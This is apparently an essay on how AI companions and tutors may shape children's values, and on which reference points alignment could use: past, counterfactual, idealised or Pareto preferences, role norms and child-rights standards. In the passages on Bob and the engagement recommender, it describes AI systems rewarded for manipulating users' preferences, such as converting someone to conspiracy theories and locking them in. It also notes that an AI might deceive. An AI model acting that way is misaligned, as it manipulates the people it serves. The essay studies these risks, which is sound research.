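Regret is better evidence. With the same numbers, Nina would have a 5% chance of regretting the influence if it was good and a 10% chance if it was bad, so her regret would raise the probability that it was bad to 67%. A company that looks only at average satisfaction would miss most of the evidence from its few regretful users.

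Howard thinks Rawls went too far in dismissing later approval altogether. All values have causes, and someone may have good reasons for a value that another person instilled in her. Nina might say that competition taught her discipline and gave her close friends among her rivals, and other people could check whether this was true. Her reasons would then support her approval, even though the companion is part of why she finds them convincing.

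Howard proposes comparing both possible futures. A parent can justify a decision by the child's later attitude if the child would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably regret the alternative. The clown's father fails a version of this test. His son's gratitude might be an adaptation to having fewer options, while a son with healthy legs would also have been glad, and his gladness would not raise that doubt.

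In Nina's case, the comparison probably doesn't settle the question. The competitive Nina is glad she had the companion, and a Nina who grew up without it might be just as glad that she plays only for fun. Howard reaches the same result for a deaf baby whose parents are deciding about cochlear implants, since the child could reasonably be glad of either choice. The parents therefore have to decide on other grounds, but that doesn't make the choices equally good.

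Preference-based alignment makes the problem worse because developers see only one of the two futures. They can collect ratings from the Nina who had the companion, but not from the Nina who would have grown up without it. A comparison group of children without companions would help if their preferences were a good guide to what hers would have been. Even then, developers might learn only that the children in each group like how they turned out.

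### Choosing for someone whose values will change

Nina's parents face the same difficulty in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes what a person cares about in ways she can't imagine beforehand, as having a child often does. She then can't choose simply by picturing each outcome and asking which she would prefer. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* also points out that when a choice will change someone's values, it is unclear whether to use the values she has now or those she will have when she lives with the results.

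Howard suggests that parents can ask adults who have been through the experience instead of imagining it. For example, hearing parents can ask deaf adults about growing up deaf. This is sensible advice, but parents can't yet follow it for AI companions because no adult has spent a whole childhood with a modern one.

Richard Pettigrew's answer to the puzzle, in his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, is to combine the values a person holds at different times, giving each of her selves some weight. In a simplified version with two selves,

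value of an option = w × (score by her present values) + (1 − w) × (score by the values that option will give her)

Suppose Nina, at nine, would give a competitive companion a score of 4 and a cooperative one a 6. At 25, she would give her upbringing a 9 if it had been competitive and an 8 if it had been cooperative. If her scores at the two ages get equal weight, the cooperative companion scores higher, 7 to 6.5. If her score at nine gets a weight of only 0.2, the competitive companion scores higher, 8 to 7.6. The two options tie when that weight is one-third.

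This makes the disagreement precise but doesn't resolve it. The outcome depends on the choice of weights, and the two selves' scores may not be on the same scale, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Children's present values also seem to deserve less weight than an adult's because they are less settled. But the less weight they get, the more the result depends on the future self's satisfaction, which the companion can influence, just as Bob's system could.

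Paul and Pettigrew also focus mainly on people who choose for themselves. An adult who decides to become a parent takes the risk of turning into someone else, whereas Nina's parents and the company take that risk on her behalf.

### How much of the change was her own?

The criteria so far concern what a child ends up wanting and whether it is good for her. Another approach is to look at how she came to want it.

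Callard's account of aspiration offers a way out of Strawson's dilemma. An aspirant works towards a value that she can't yet fully appreciate. A student who is bored by classical music might keep going to concerts because she suspects that she is missing something. The value she is trying to acquire doesn't follow from her old ones, but it isn't an accident either, because she judges her progress by the person she is trying to become. She relies on help from teachers and friends who already love what she is learning to love, but they can't do the work for her.

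Nina's history could have fit this description if she had noticed that other children found something in chess that she didn't, asked the companion to coach her, and kept going through months of losing. The companion would then have been more like a teacher. In the original case, though, she was not trying to become competitive. She played because the games were fun, and the scores gradually made her competitive.

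Callard doesn't propose aspiration as a strict test of upbringing, and it works better as a scale. Nearly all upbringing would fail a strict test, since few nine-year-olds set out to acquire honesty. A child who asks questions and practises because she wants to improve plays a larger part in the change than one who only responds to rewards. An AI companion designed to be as effortless as possible may make aspiration harder, because it offers an easy pleasure whenever the work becomes dull.

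*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper by the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann, applies similar ideas to AI. Ammann argues that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI increasingly affects which changes happen. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. In her view, legitimacy depends on how a value changes, not on whether the new value is good. She suggests judging it by how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

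Ammann compares three ways people come to love jazz. One man works at it over several weeks of listening, which seems legitimate. A woman learns to love it in a cult that uses coercive persuasion, which does not seem legitimate. The third person becomes obsessed after a recommendation algorithm keeps showing them jazz videos. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because nobody coerced the viewer, but the viewer had no particular interest in jazz to begin with and the platform had commercial reasons for showing the videos.

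Nina's case is closest to the third, and her age makes it more troubling. To change course, she would have to notice that she was becoming more competitive, understand that the companion was contributing to it, and be able to turn off the scores without losing a companion she was fond of. A nine-year-old might manage none of these. A company could make all three easier, for example by letting children play without scores and telling parents what the companion tends to encourage.

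One drawback of the criterion is that it would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, although many people would welcome the result. It also can't fully apply to young children, because they direct little of their own upbringing. A reasonable version for them would require that they have as much control as they can use at their age, and that their upbringing leave them able to question its results later. This is close to Gutmann's principle of nonrepression. Of the criteria discussed here, this one best explains what is wrong with Nina's companion, because it doesn't depend on showing that competition is bad or that she regrets it.

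### Should AI teach children morals on purpose?

If AI influences children's values anyway, developers might do better to choose that influence openly. The neutral chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested still briefly shifted adults towards valuing personal success, so telling an AI not to advocate values may not prevent it from influencing them. If a company or school states what its AI should teach, parents and critics can challenge those aims. The company or school can also test whether the AI has the intended effect, which is difficult if nobody has specified that effect.

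Constantinescu, Uszkai and colleagues (2022) argue in *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* that robots can also help children practise virtues. They accept that a robot can't be a true friend in Aristotle's sense, because that requires two people of good character who each wish the other well. But children explore friendship through play too, and a robot might let them exercise affection, moral imagination and reasoning, as an imaginary friend or a favourite toy does. A companion could ask Nina, for instance, what she would do if a friend stopped enjoying their games because Nina always won.

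Constantinescu and colleagues set conditions for robots that help shape a child's values. Designers should not present the robot as equivalent to a human companion or have it return affection like a true friend. The robot should give children new challenges to reason about, and identifiable adults should be responsible when things go wrong. Many AI companions fail the first condition because they are designed to act as friends.

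Some philosophers doubt that such practice works. Robert Sparrow points out that a child who enjoys kicking a robot dog may be developing a cruel character, but a child who is kind to it isn't necessarily developing a good one, because the robot has no welfare for the kindness to improve. Shannon Vallor argues that people acquire moral skills through repeated practice, with good models to copy and feedback on their failures. A companion that is always available gives a child little reason to learn patience. These worries depend partly on the design. A chatbot can tell a child to wait, and it can object to rudeness, which the simpler robots in this debate normally didn't do. But no long-term study shows whether children would carry the lesson over to other people.

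The political objection is harder to answer with better design. Lyu and colleagues moved adults towards opposite moral theories by changing a chatbot's instructions, and a government or company could use the same method to teach obedience or brand loyalty. Deliberate teaching might also be more effective than accidental influence, so any mistakes in it could do more harm. And people who think children should learn fairness often disagree about what is fair.

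These objections count strongly against letting a company choose a full set of values for children, but less against teaching a few virtues that help children judge for themselves. An AI tutor could reasonably teach pupils to tell the truth, listen to opponents and ask for reasons, if a public body had agreed to this and teachers could see how the tutor did it. Even that is not neutral, because some parents want their children to accept certain beliefs without question. Gutmann replies that a democracy may insist on these virtues because its citizens need them to govern together. Encouraging a love of competition has no such justification. A tutor could discuss it, and a child could choose to pursue it, but the tutor's maker has no good claim to promote it to millions of children.

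Suppose instead that an elected school board had approved Nina's companion, her parents had understood it, and she had chosen the competitive games herself and could have stopped at any time. Her love of competition would be legitimate by nearly all of these criteria. Her ratings would still be a poor test of whether companions should encourage competition, because a companion helped form the standard she uses. Asking what she would prefer if she were better informed and had time to reflect might help, but she would start from the values she already has.

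## Can past, hypothetical or idealised preferences serve as a fixed reference?

To judge Nina's companion properly, developers need a reference point, meaning a standard that the companion has not shaped. They might use what Nina wanted before she got the companion, what she would have wanted without it, or what children without companions want. They might also ask what a wiser Nina would want, or what all her possible later selves could accept. Researchers developed most of these ideas with adults in mind, and nearly all of them are harder to apply to a child.

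### Preferences recorded before AI

The simplest proposal is to record what people want before AI influences them and to keep using that record. For one person, the record could be a questionnaire for nine-year-old Nina the day before the companion arrives. For a population, it could be an archive of comparisons made by adults who grew up before ChatGPT.

In the dynamic-reward model, where an AI's actions can change the person who scores them, this amounts to scoring every step by the person's initial preferences, θ₀:

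total score = sum over all steps of R_θ₀(s, a, s′)

Carroll and colleagues show that an AI optimising for θ₀ can have a reason to influence people, even though nothing it does can change θ₀. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when developers record his preferences. The best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he loses interest, to convert him back, an effect called lock-in. Recording his preferences again every year might not end it, because if the system has kept Bob unchanged, he would give the same answers. A more realistic case is Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It goes on encouraging them even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

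An AI judged by someone's initial preferences can even be rewarded for changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he finds he hates. It keeps pushing because its reward depends only on his original ambition.

An adult might reasonably accept some risk of being held to outdated preferences during a short task. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest using a fixed initial state where designers expect relatively little change, which almost by definition excludes childhood. A tutor that served a fifteen-year-old according to her tastes at nine would be holding her back. A nine-year-old may also have no settled preference to record on many of the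 questions that matter most later, such as careers and politics.

An archive of adults' preferences doesn't hold any child to their own earlier preferences, but it gives one generation lasting influence over later ones. If developers had built such an archive fifty years ago and still used it, today's AI would reflect the attitudes of that time to same-sex marriage. An archive is more useful for measuring change. Developers could put the same comparisons to new raters every few years and see how far the answers had moved, provided they knew how much answers vary even when preferences haven't changed.

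Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this variation. They asked laypeople which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as the number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. These participants differed from their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

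Variation of this size can easily look like a change in preferences. Suppose a girl departs from her usual answer 10% of the time, at random. Her answers to the same question on two occasions will then differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), even if her preferences are exactly the same. If a share c of her preferences really do reverse between nine and eighteen, then

share of answers that differ = 0.18 + 0.64c

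A researcher who found that 34% of her answers had changed should conclude that about 25% of her preferences had. Researchers can estimate the 18% of answers that change even when preferences don't by repeating questions within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did.

Finding out why a preference changed is harder. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. Nearly half of the participants gave fairly stable answers and came to rely on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought mattered. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and respect changes that came from reflection, but both produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices. Their study lasted days and did not test AI influence. A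 child's preferences would really change far more over nine years, and she may not be able to give her reasons at the start.

### What she would have wanted without AI

A no-AI baseline avoids lock-in because it develops as the child does. It holds fixed a path rather than a set of preferences: how her preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues turn this into an objective that scores each step by the preferences she might have had by then:

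score of a step at time t = sum over all θ of P(θ at time t | doing nothing) × R_θ(s, a, s′)

Suppose a girl would have had a 70% chance of enjoying history at thirteen had she grown up without AI. If she enjoyed it, she would rate a demanding history lesson +10, and otherwise −2. The lesson therefore scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4, whatever an AI tutor has done to her actual tastes, so the tutor gains nothing by making her easier to please.

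This "natural shifts" objective can still reward influence. Derek would have kept his ambition without AI, so the AI still pushes him into poetry. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a stricter objective, which lets the AI satisfy a person's current preferences only through policies that leave θ to develop exactly as it would have without the AI. In most of their examples, the best policy under this objective is to do nothing. It would also make teaching almost impossible, since θ includes any beliefs that affect how the pupil judges the system. A tutor that taught her to spot a bad argument, for example, would change how she evaluates its answers.

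Both objectives also treat the natural path as good enough. Without AI, a child might grow up in a home where nobody reads, or learn from an uncle to despise foreigners. If an AI helped her become more curious or tolerant than she would otherwise have been, neither objective would give it credit for the change itself.

A baseline is difficult to measure even for adults. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) defines the ideal baseline as the preferences people would have if they could access and take in all content. Since no such people exist, the researchers substitute the preferences people would develop if a recommender picked content at random. In a test on simulated users, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences users held at each step, but −1.09 when judged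 by the random baseline. When the researchers penalised departures from both the users' initial preferences and the random baseline, the two scores were 5.28 and 4.57. A baseline can therefore help detect and reduce a shift in preferences, with some loss of engagement, at least in a simulation designed to contain an incentive to shift them.

A random recommender has no good equivalent in tutoring, because a tutor that gave random answers would be a bad tutor rather than an absent one. Even random recommendations caused some drift in a similar simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that designers could also estimate the natural path by simulating a default policy they trust or by using a rule for how preferences usually develop. For children, such a rule would have to come from earlier cohorts, whose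 childhoods differed in many ways besides AI.

It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a system that has to reply. Refusing to answer a lonely child is a response, and it may affect her more than a dull answer would. Even in a simple example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues had to define inaction, and they admit that their choice, showing ordinary news, is somewhat arbitrary.

The larger difficulty is that AI can reach a child through other people. If Nina lost her companion, her friends might still have theirs, her mother might still ask ChatGPT how to handle a quarrel, and her history textbook's author might have drafted it with a language model. Suppose Nina would score 50 on a scale of competitiveness if nobody used AI, 54 if everyone but her used it, and 60 if she used it too. Her companion then raised her score by 6 points, and AI as a whole raised it by 10. If other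 companies made the AI that everyone else uses, the 6 points are the right figure for judging the company that made her companion. A government worried about a whole cohort needs the 10-point figure, which nobody can estimate by taking AI away from one child.

Nina would also have spent the time on something else, and might well have watched YouTube, which uses AI to recommend videos. A baseline without chatbots would therefore still include a lot of AI influence, while a baseline without any AI would describe a childhood that few children have had for years.

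### Children who use AI less

Nobody can observe the same child growing up both with and without AI, but researchers can compare groups of children. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the standard theory of such comparisons to preference data. Each person has two potential outcomes, one with a treatment and one without it, and researchers see only one of them. A difference between groups shows the effect of the treatment only if the groups would otherwise have been alike.

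In one of their examples, medical experts ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and rate them highly. A developer who didn't know who was rating could conclude that jargon makes answers better, when it merely suits experts. Comparisons of children who do and don't use AI have a similar problem:

difference between users and non-users = effect on users + difference that would have existed anyway

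Suppose children who use AI score 60 for independence and non-users score 50. If the users would have scored 57 without AI, then AI accounts for only 3 of the 10 points. Parents who forbid chatbots probably also teach their children many other things differently. Researchers can compare users with non-users who have similar families and personalities, but they can match children only on traits they have measured, and they need enough children of each kind in both groups. This gets harder as AI use spreads, because the remaining non-users are fewer and more unusual.

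Earlier cohorts offer a larger comparison group, and surveys have already recorded many of their values, but they also grew up with different economic conditions, politics and media.

Governments could create a better comparison by introducing AI tutors to schools in stages. If a lottery decided which schools went first, researchers could compare how students' values changed in early and late schools, as in the Chinese textbook study. The comparison would end when the last schools joined, so if they joined two years after the first, researchers couldn't measure the effect of a whole childhood with AI.

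It may also need a very large number of children. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs roughly

children in each group = 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2, about the largest that the Chinese textbook had, would take 400 children in each group. But fewer than a fifth of the students in Estonia's programme used its application each week. If the application changed only a fifth of the students by 0.2, the average difference would be 0.04, and detecting it would take 10,000 in each group. That would require all of Estonia's first intake of about 20,000, and the study would need even more because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another. Most Estonian students were also already using commercial chatbots, so the study would measure the effect of adding an official tutor, not the effect of AI.

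Researchers could instead run a randomised trial like the German mentoring study, but they would have to keep track of the children for years. Of the 1,410 people who took part in Keswani and colleagues' study, only 132 passed the attention checks and completed all five sessions, even though the sessions spanned only about two weeks. If the children who dropped out of a long trial were mainly those who had grown bored with the AI, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable. Random variation in answers is less of a problem in a trial than in studying a single child. If everyone departs from their usual answer 10% of the time, a true rise from 60% to 70% in the share who prefer one option appears as a rise from 58% to 66%, which understates the change but is still detectable.

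Children also influence one another, so a trial within one class can miss part of the effect. Suppose researchers give AI tutors to half the pupils in some schools and to none in others. Pupils in the schools without tutors score 50 on average. In the schools with tutors, the pupils who have one average 56 and their classmates average 52. A comparison within those schools would put the effect at 4 points. A comparison with the schools without tutors would put it at 6 points for the tutored pupils and 2 for their classmates. Even this design would miss any influence that reached all the schools, for example through television or a shared textbook.

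Ethics further limits which comparisons researchers can make. A lottery is fair when a government can't supply every school at once, but withholding a useful tutor for nine years to preserve a comparison group would be hard to defend. So would giving nine-year-olds a companion that the researchers suspected of harming them. Comparing two versions of a tutor raises fewer objections, but it leaves no group without AI. Parents can consent for young children, but the children should still be free to stop, and each child who stops weakens the comparison.

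Such a study would still be worth running because it could estimate how far a cohort moves towards the values its AI expresses, a number that had to be assumed in the earlier cohort illustration. It would be less useful for setting the standard, because developers would still have to decide which group had the better values.

### What she would want if she were wiser

Another approach holds fixed a method of improving preferences. The best-known version is the goal that AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed for an extremely powerful AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). According to LessWrong's summary of the same name, the AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on the desires that converge.

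Idealising Nina's preferences could remove the companion's influence or magnify it, depending on where reflection leads. If she loves competition only because she never noticed how it hurt her friends, she might change her mind once she was better informed, and the companion's influence would disappear. Suppose that, on a competitiveness scale from 0 to 1, Nina would have been at 0.4 without the companion and is at 0.6 with it. If reflection takes everyone to 0.5, it removes the companion's influence completely. But reflection might instead make people more consistent, so that those who start below 0.5 end at 0.2 and those who start above it end at 0.8. The difference the companion made would then triple, from 0.2 to 0.6.

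Nobody knows whether people's idealised preferences would converge, and the answer may depend on the subject. People who disagree about whether a medicine works have some reason to converge, because they can look at the same evidence. It is less clear what evidence would lead someone who loves winning and someone who plays for fun to agree. One person may also have several ideal selves. Someone who trained with serious athletes and then worked in a hospice might reach a different view than if she had done these things in the opposite order, and neither version of her would have the authority to overrule the other.

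Several writers doubt that reflection leads to a single answer. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that idealised values can't provide a privileged standard without strong empirical assumptions, and that people have to decide how much authority to give their hypothetical selves. *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (2026) shows, in a formal model of people who choose their own worldviews, that someone who starts with a mixture may never settle on one. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal and points instead to the particular moralities of different cultures. A commenter in the online discussion *CEV* says that agreement becomes harder to reach the further one extrapolates. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at human flourishing without assuming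 that it has one coherent endpoint.

These are mostly philosophical arguments, and they don't rule out convergence on some important values. But a developer who relies on idealisation to remove AI's influence needs convergence to happen, and has no evidence that it would.

Developers cannot measure idealised preferences directly, because they cannot put anyone in the required state of mind. They could try to infer these preferences from ordinary behaviour by correcting for mistakes, but they would need to know which behaviour is mistaken. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a method that assumes people choose well might infer that a weak chess player wants to lose. They also cite work showing that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases from their behaviour. If an AI instead predicted what people would prefer in the required state of mind, its own biases might affect the prediction,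 particularly if developers had trained it on the preferences in question.

Even a perfect prediction of what idealised people would prefer might not be a safe standard. *Position* notes that idealised people might approve of some well-meant deception, in which case an AI that followed their preferences would deceive.

Idealised preferences are harder to define for children than for adults. An adult can imagine knowing more and still being recognisably herself, but a nine-year-old with an adult's knowledge and reasoning is no longer much like a nine-year-old. To idealise her preferences, someone has to imagine her growing up, which means choosing an upbringing for her. If that upbringing includes AI, then AI still influences her preferences. If it doesn't, the proposal depends on the no-AI baseline and has all its difficulties.

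A modest version may still help with matters of fact. Developers could tell raters what studies have found about a product's effect on sleep or friendships and ask them to judge again. Kanwal and Tran propose another partial test, which uses a real person instead of an ideal one. It judges a course of events by the person's final preferences and limits how dissatisfied she may be with it, compared with changes that were readily available. This would catch a tutor whose pupils came to regret using it, but it would miss Bob's case because he is delighted to have become a conspiracy theorist.

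### What all her later selves could accept

The remaining proposal doesn't require anyone to decide which self is right. Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected score of the policy by θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing by θ, for every reachable θ

Their rule, ParetoUD, picks a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. The rule never adds one self's score to another's, so the scores don't have to be on the same scale. That avoids a serious weakness of the objective that rewarded Bob's conversion.

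Suppose a girl could grow up to be a scholar or a musician, and her AI tutor has to commit to one of four policies.

| What the tutor does | Scholar's score | Musician's score | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes study | +10 | −4 | No |
| Pushes music | −4 | +10 | No |
| Teaches reading | +5 | +5 | Yes |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Pushing study would leave the musician worse off than doing nothing, as pushing music would the scholar. Only teaching reading and doing nothing pass, and the rule selects reading because both selves prefer it. Learning to read may well change the girl, but in a way that either later self would welcome. If the musician gave reading −1 instead of +5, only doing nothing would pass, even though it would leave the scholar 5 points worse off than teaching reading would and the musician just 1 point better off.

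The example depends on the tutor having to commit to one policy. Because the rule uses expected scores, a tutor that could toss a coin between pushing study and pushing music would satisfy it by offering each self an average of +3. In the version where the musician dislikes reading, the coin toss would even beat doing nothing. But whichever way the coin landed, the tutor would do something that one self rates at −4. A school that wanted to protect every possible self would have to apply the rule to what the tutor actually does rather than to the average of what it might do.

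The rule can also fail to settle a choice. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome. The rule permits encouraging either career but doesn't determine which is better.

The rule's main weakness is that every self has a veto. If each self independently approves of a policy 95% of the time, the policy passes about 90% of the time with two selves and less than 8% of the time with fifty. Real selves would agree more often than this because they share a childhood, but a young child could become many different people. The rule also counts selves that only manipulation could produce. The converted Bob has a veto, so doing nothing is the only policy that passes in his case. As a result, the more ways an AI has of changing a child, the less the rule may allow it to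 do, which some parents might consider an advantage.

To apply the rule, researchers would need to know how selves who don't exist yet would score a policy. Carroll and colleagues suggest learning a person's possible preferences from a large and varied group of other people, assuming that different people can be in the same state of mind and change in the same ways. The preferences of adult scholars and musicians could then indicate what the girl might come to prefer. But for children who grow up with AI, there are not yet any adults who grew up the same way.

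The scores also depend on what would happen if the tutor did nothing. If a human teacher would have taught the girl to read anyway, the AI's lessons might add little or even be worse than doing nothing. If she would otherwise have remained illiterate, doing nothing is a poor standard of safety. The rule protects a child from changes that some later self would regret, but not from a bad starting point.

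When inaction is the only option that passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. That is a reasonable question about Nina's companion, since a grown-up Nina who played only for fun might well reject the companion. The question is less helpful to a school that has to divide its timetable between music and science. The school has to teach something, and however it divides the hours, some adult that a pupil might become will wish it had chosen differently.

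## Can standards other than preferences, or limits on influence, take their place?

Past, hypothetical and idealised preferences are all hard to use as reference points because someone has to work out what a child wants, would have wanted or will want. Developers could instead judge an AI tutor by whether it does what a good tutor should do, whatever its pupils think of it. Or they could keep using preferences but limit how far an AI system may change the people who use it.

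### Norms for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with the norms of their social role rather than with anyone's preferences. People already judge teachers this way, and consider a teacher who hands out the answers a bad one even if her students adore her.

They argue that RLHF partly works like this already, although developers describe it differently. Developers usually ask raters which reply is more helpful, harmless or truthful, not which they would enjoy more. The rater's choice is then evidence about a standard, like an examiner's mark.

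Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketch what such a standard might contain for a general-purpose assistant. Under their standard, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets her values change through exploration and reflection but doesn't manipulate them. It also won't help her harm others.

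A role standard would change the incentives of the maths tutor that earned high ratings by making its pupil dependent on finished solutions. If developers scored the tutor by whether the pupil could solve new problems alone at the end of the year, making her love finished solutions would lower its score, however satisfied she was. Her preferences would still be useful, for example in showing which explanations she finds clear. But the tutor could raise its score by narrowing her interests to whatever the test covers, so the developers would have to choose the test carefully.

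Companions are harder to judge because society hasn't settled what they are for. If Nina's companion is a kind of friend, it may take her side in a quarrel. If it is a babysitter, it answers to her parents. If it is a toy, keeping score is normal. Each role would lead to a different verdict on the ranked games that made her competitive.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these norms and ideally agree on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. This can protect a minority better than a vote. In one of their examples, copyright holders could veto the copying of their stories even if most users would enjoy it. By similar reasoning, parents of anxious children might block ranked games that most children like.

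But a nine-year-old can't bargain with a company as an equal, so adults would have to negotiate for her. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that the quality of negotiated norms may depend on a community's means of taking part. Parents with free evenings and schools with lawyers would probably have more say than the families whose children use AI companions most.

When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms they would hypothetically agree to, or letting each party run its own AI where the effects on others are small. A family's choice of AI companion affects other families more than it may seem to, because the children's later ratings and votes will help set the standard for everyone's AI. Any upbringing affects others in this way, so the effect doesn't justify overriding parents, but it does give other people a legitimate interest in what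 a company's companions encourage across millions of homes.

### Children's rights and development

Governments have already negotiated one standard for how to treat children, the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989). It came into force in 1990, but the United States, where many of the leading chatbots come from, has never ratified it. According to the Council of Europe's summary, also titled *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a child's best interests must be a primary consideration, states must respect parents' responsibilities, and children have a right to freedom of thought and to have their views taken seriously.

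Article 29, on the aims of education, is the part that deals most directly with values. According to CRIN's *Article 29*, a page from a children's rights network, education should develop a child's personality and talents and prepare her for responsible life in a free society. It should also teach her to respect human rights, her parents, her own culture and values, her country's values and other civilisations.

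Unlike preference data, this is a statement of which values education should encourage. A tutor that mocked a pupil's religion would fail this standard even if the class rated the jokes highly. The article is less helpful in Nina's case, because competition can develop a child's talents and the text gives no guidance on how much is too much. Its aims can also conflict, for instance when a country's values include contempt for a neighbour. A chatbot used worldwide would face many such conflicts at once. Vosloo and Aptel (2025), in *Beyond algorithms*, name global scale as one of three signals of how chatbots may change childhood, along with persuasive ability and designed personalities.

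UN bodies are now working out what the Convention on the Rights of the Child means for AI. The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), issued by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) with UNICEF and others, acknowledges that the Convention does not directly address AI. It counts moral development among a child's best interests and calls for any AI that mimics human interaction to have safeguards against unhealthy emotional attachment.

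The third edition of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* (2025) has ten requirements and new material on AI companions. One requirement is to support children's best interests, development and well-being, but none of the ten headings names a particular value. UNICEF's latest advice is *When AI becomes a friend*, a June 2026 policy brief that compares the rules in six jurisdictions. UNICEF published recommendations for companies alongside it.

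Developmental outcomes are easier to measure than rights. The mentoring trial in Germany assessed mentors partly by whether children shared more with a child they didn't know, not by whether they liked their mentors. Developers could likewise judge an AI companion by whether its users keep their friends, sleep enough and can handle a disagreement.

Nearly everyone wants children to read and to have friends, so for these goals the standard would depend little on preferences that AI had shaped. People agree much less about how competitive or obedient a child should be, so even if researchers could measure these traits accurately, they might still not know what level to aim for.

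### Who will interpret the standards later?

People who grew up with AI will eventually interpret and amend these standards. Something similar has already happened with digital technology. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child consulted children while writing *General comment No. 25* (2021), which explains how the Convention applies to the digital environment. One child said that digital technology "introduced me to major aspects of how I identify myself". The committee was right to consult children, who have a right to be heard, but this meant that people whom the technology had helped to form also helped to interpret the standard for judging it.

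Defenders of written standards can reply that a public text still slows the drift and makes it visible. The cohort illustration, in which κ is the AI's influence on each cohort and δ is the repeated training error, gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose people wrote a standard at the no-AI baseline, and developers now train AI on the standard instead of on preferences. Those who interpret it give a weight μ to its original meaning and the rest to their own values. People then settle at

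distance above the baseline = κδ / (1 − κ(1 − μ))

With κ at 0.8 and δ at 0.1, they end up 0.4 above the baseline if interpreters ignore the original meaning, 0.13 if interpreters give it half the weight, and 0.08 if interpreters follow it completely. A text that interpreters only half follow would prevent two-thirds of the drift. Even following it completely would leave some drift, because the training error remains and people still move towards the AI.

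In the half-weight case, the AI settles 0.17 above the baseline and only 0.03 from its users, but comparing the AI and its users with the original text would show that both had moved.

That comparison requires a record of what the text originally meant. Its writers could leave a set of worked cases, such as 200 tutoring sessions with a verdict on whether each tutor respected the pupil's freedom of thought. In 2045, new judges could decide the same cases without seeing the old verdicts. If their verdicts differed from the old ones in 50 cases, and two panels in 2026 had differed from each other in only 20, the interpretation of the text would probably have changed. The writers should also record their reasons. Li describes proposals for "thick" values, which include a justification for making something a norm, and later judges could use such reasons to argue about whether a change was an improvement.

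People may not object to drift even when they can see it. A generation content with its values may see the difference from 2026 as progress, and it may be right. Standards that are slow to change can also become outdated and hold people back, just as an outdated assistant can. The UN joint statement calls on states to review policies and technical standards regularly. A reasonable compromise would be to update technical rules often but change the aims only through a slower public process.

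### Limits on how AI changes people

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI will influence preferences and try to set conditions on how. Their Constructive Alignment treats this as a control problem, the kind engineers face when they steer something whose state keeps changing, such as an aircraft. At each step, the state consists of the world x, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs b. The next state depends on the current one, on the AI's action a and on the interaction design m:

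probability of the next x′, θ′ and b′ = P(x′, θ′, b′ | x, θ, b, a, m)

The model resembles the one behind Bob and the conspiracy theories, but it treats beliefs and preferences separately, and it distinguishes the AI's actions from the design around them. For example, Nina's companion takes an action when it congratulates her, while the scoreboard is part of the design, which people at the company chose and a regulator could change. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate that, using only policies that meet five conditions.

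| Condition | What it requires | Would Nina's companion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values | Probably, since she now sees herself as a competitor |
| Reflective endorsement | Little dissatisfaction when she looks back at the end | Yes, she is glad at 25 |
| Bounded influence | Preferences that stay close to those she would have had under a baseline policy | Depends on the baseline and the limit |
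| Epistemic integrity | No increase in factual errors that affect her preferences | Yes, unless it misled her, for example about her ranking |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | More effort to keep her options open when it is unclear what she wants | Doubtful, since she was nine and unsettled |

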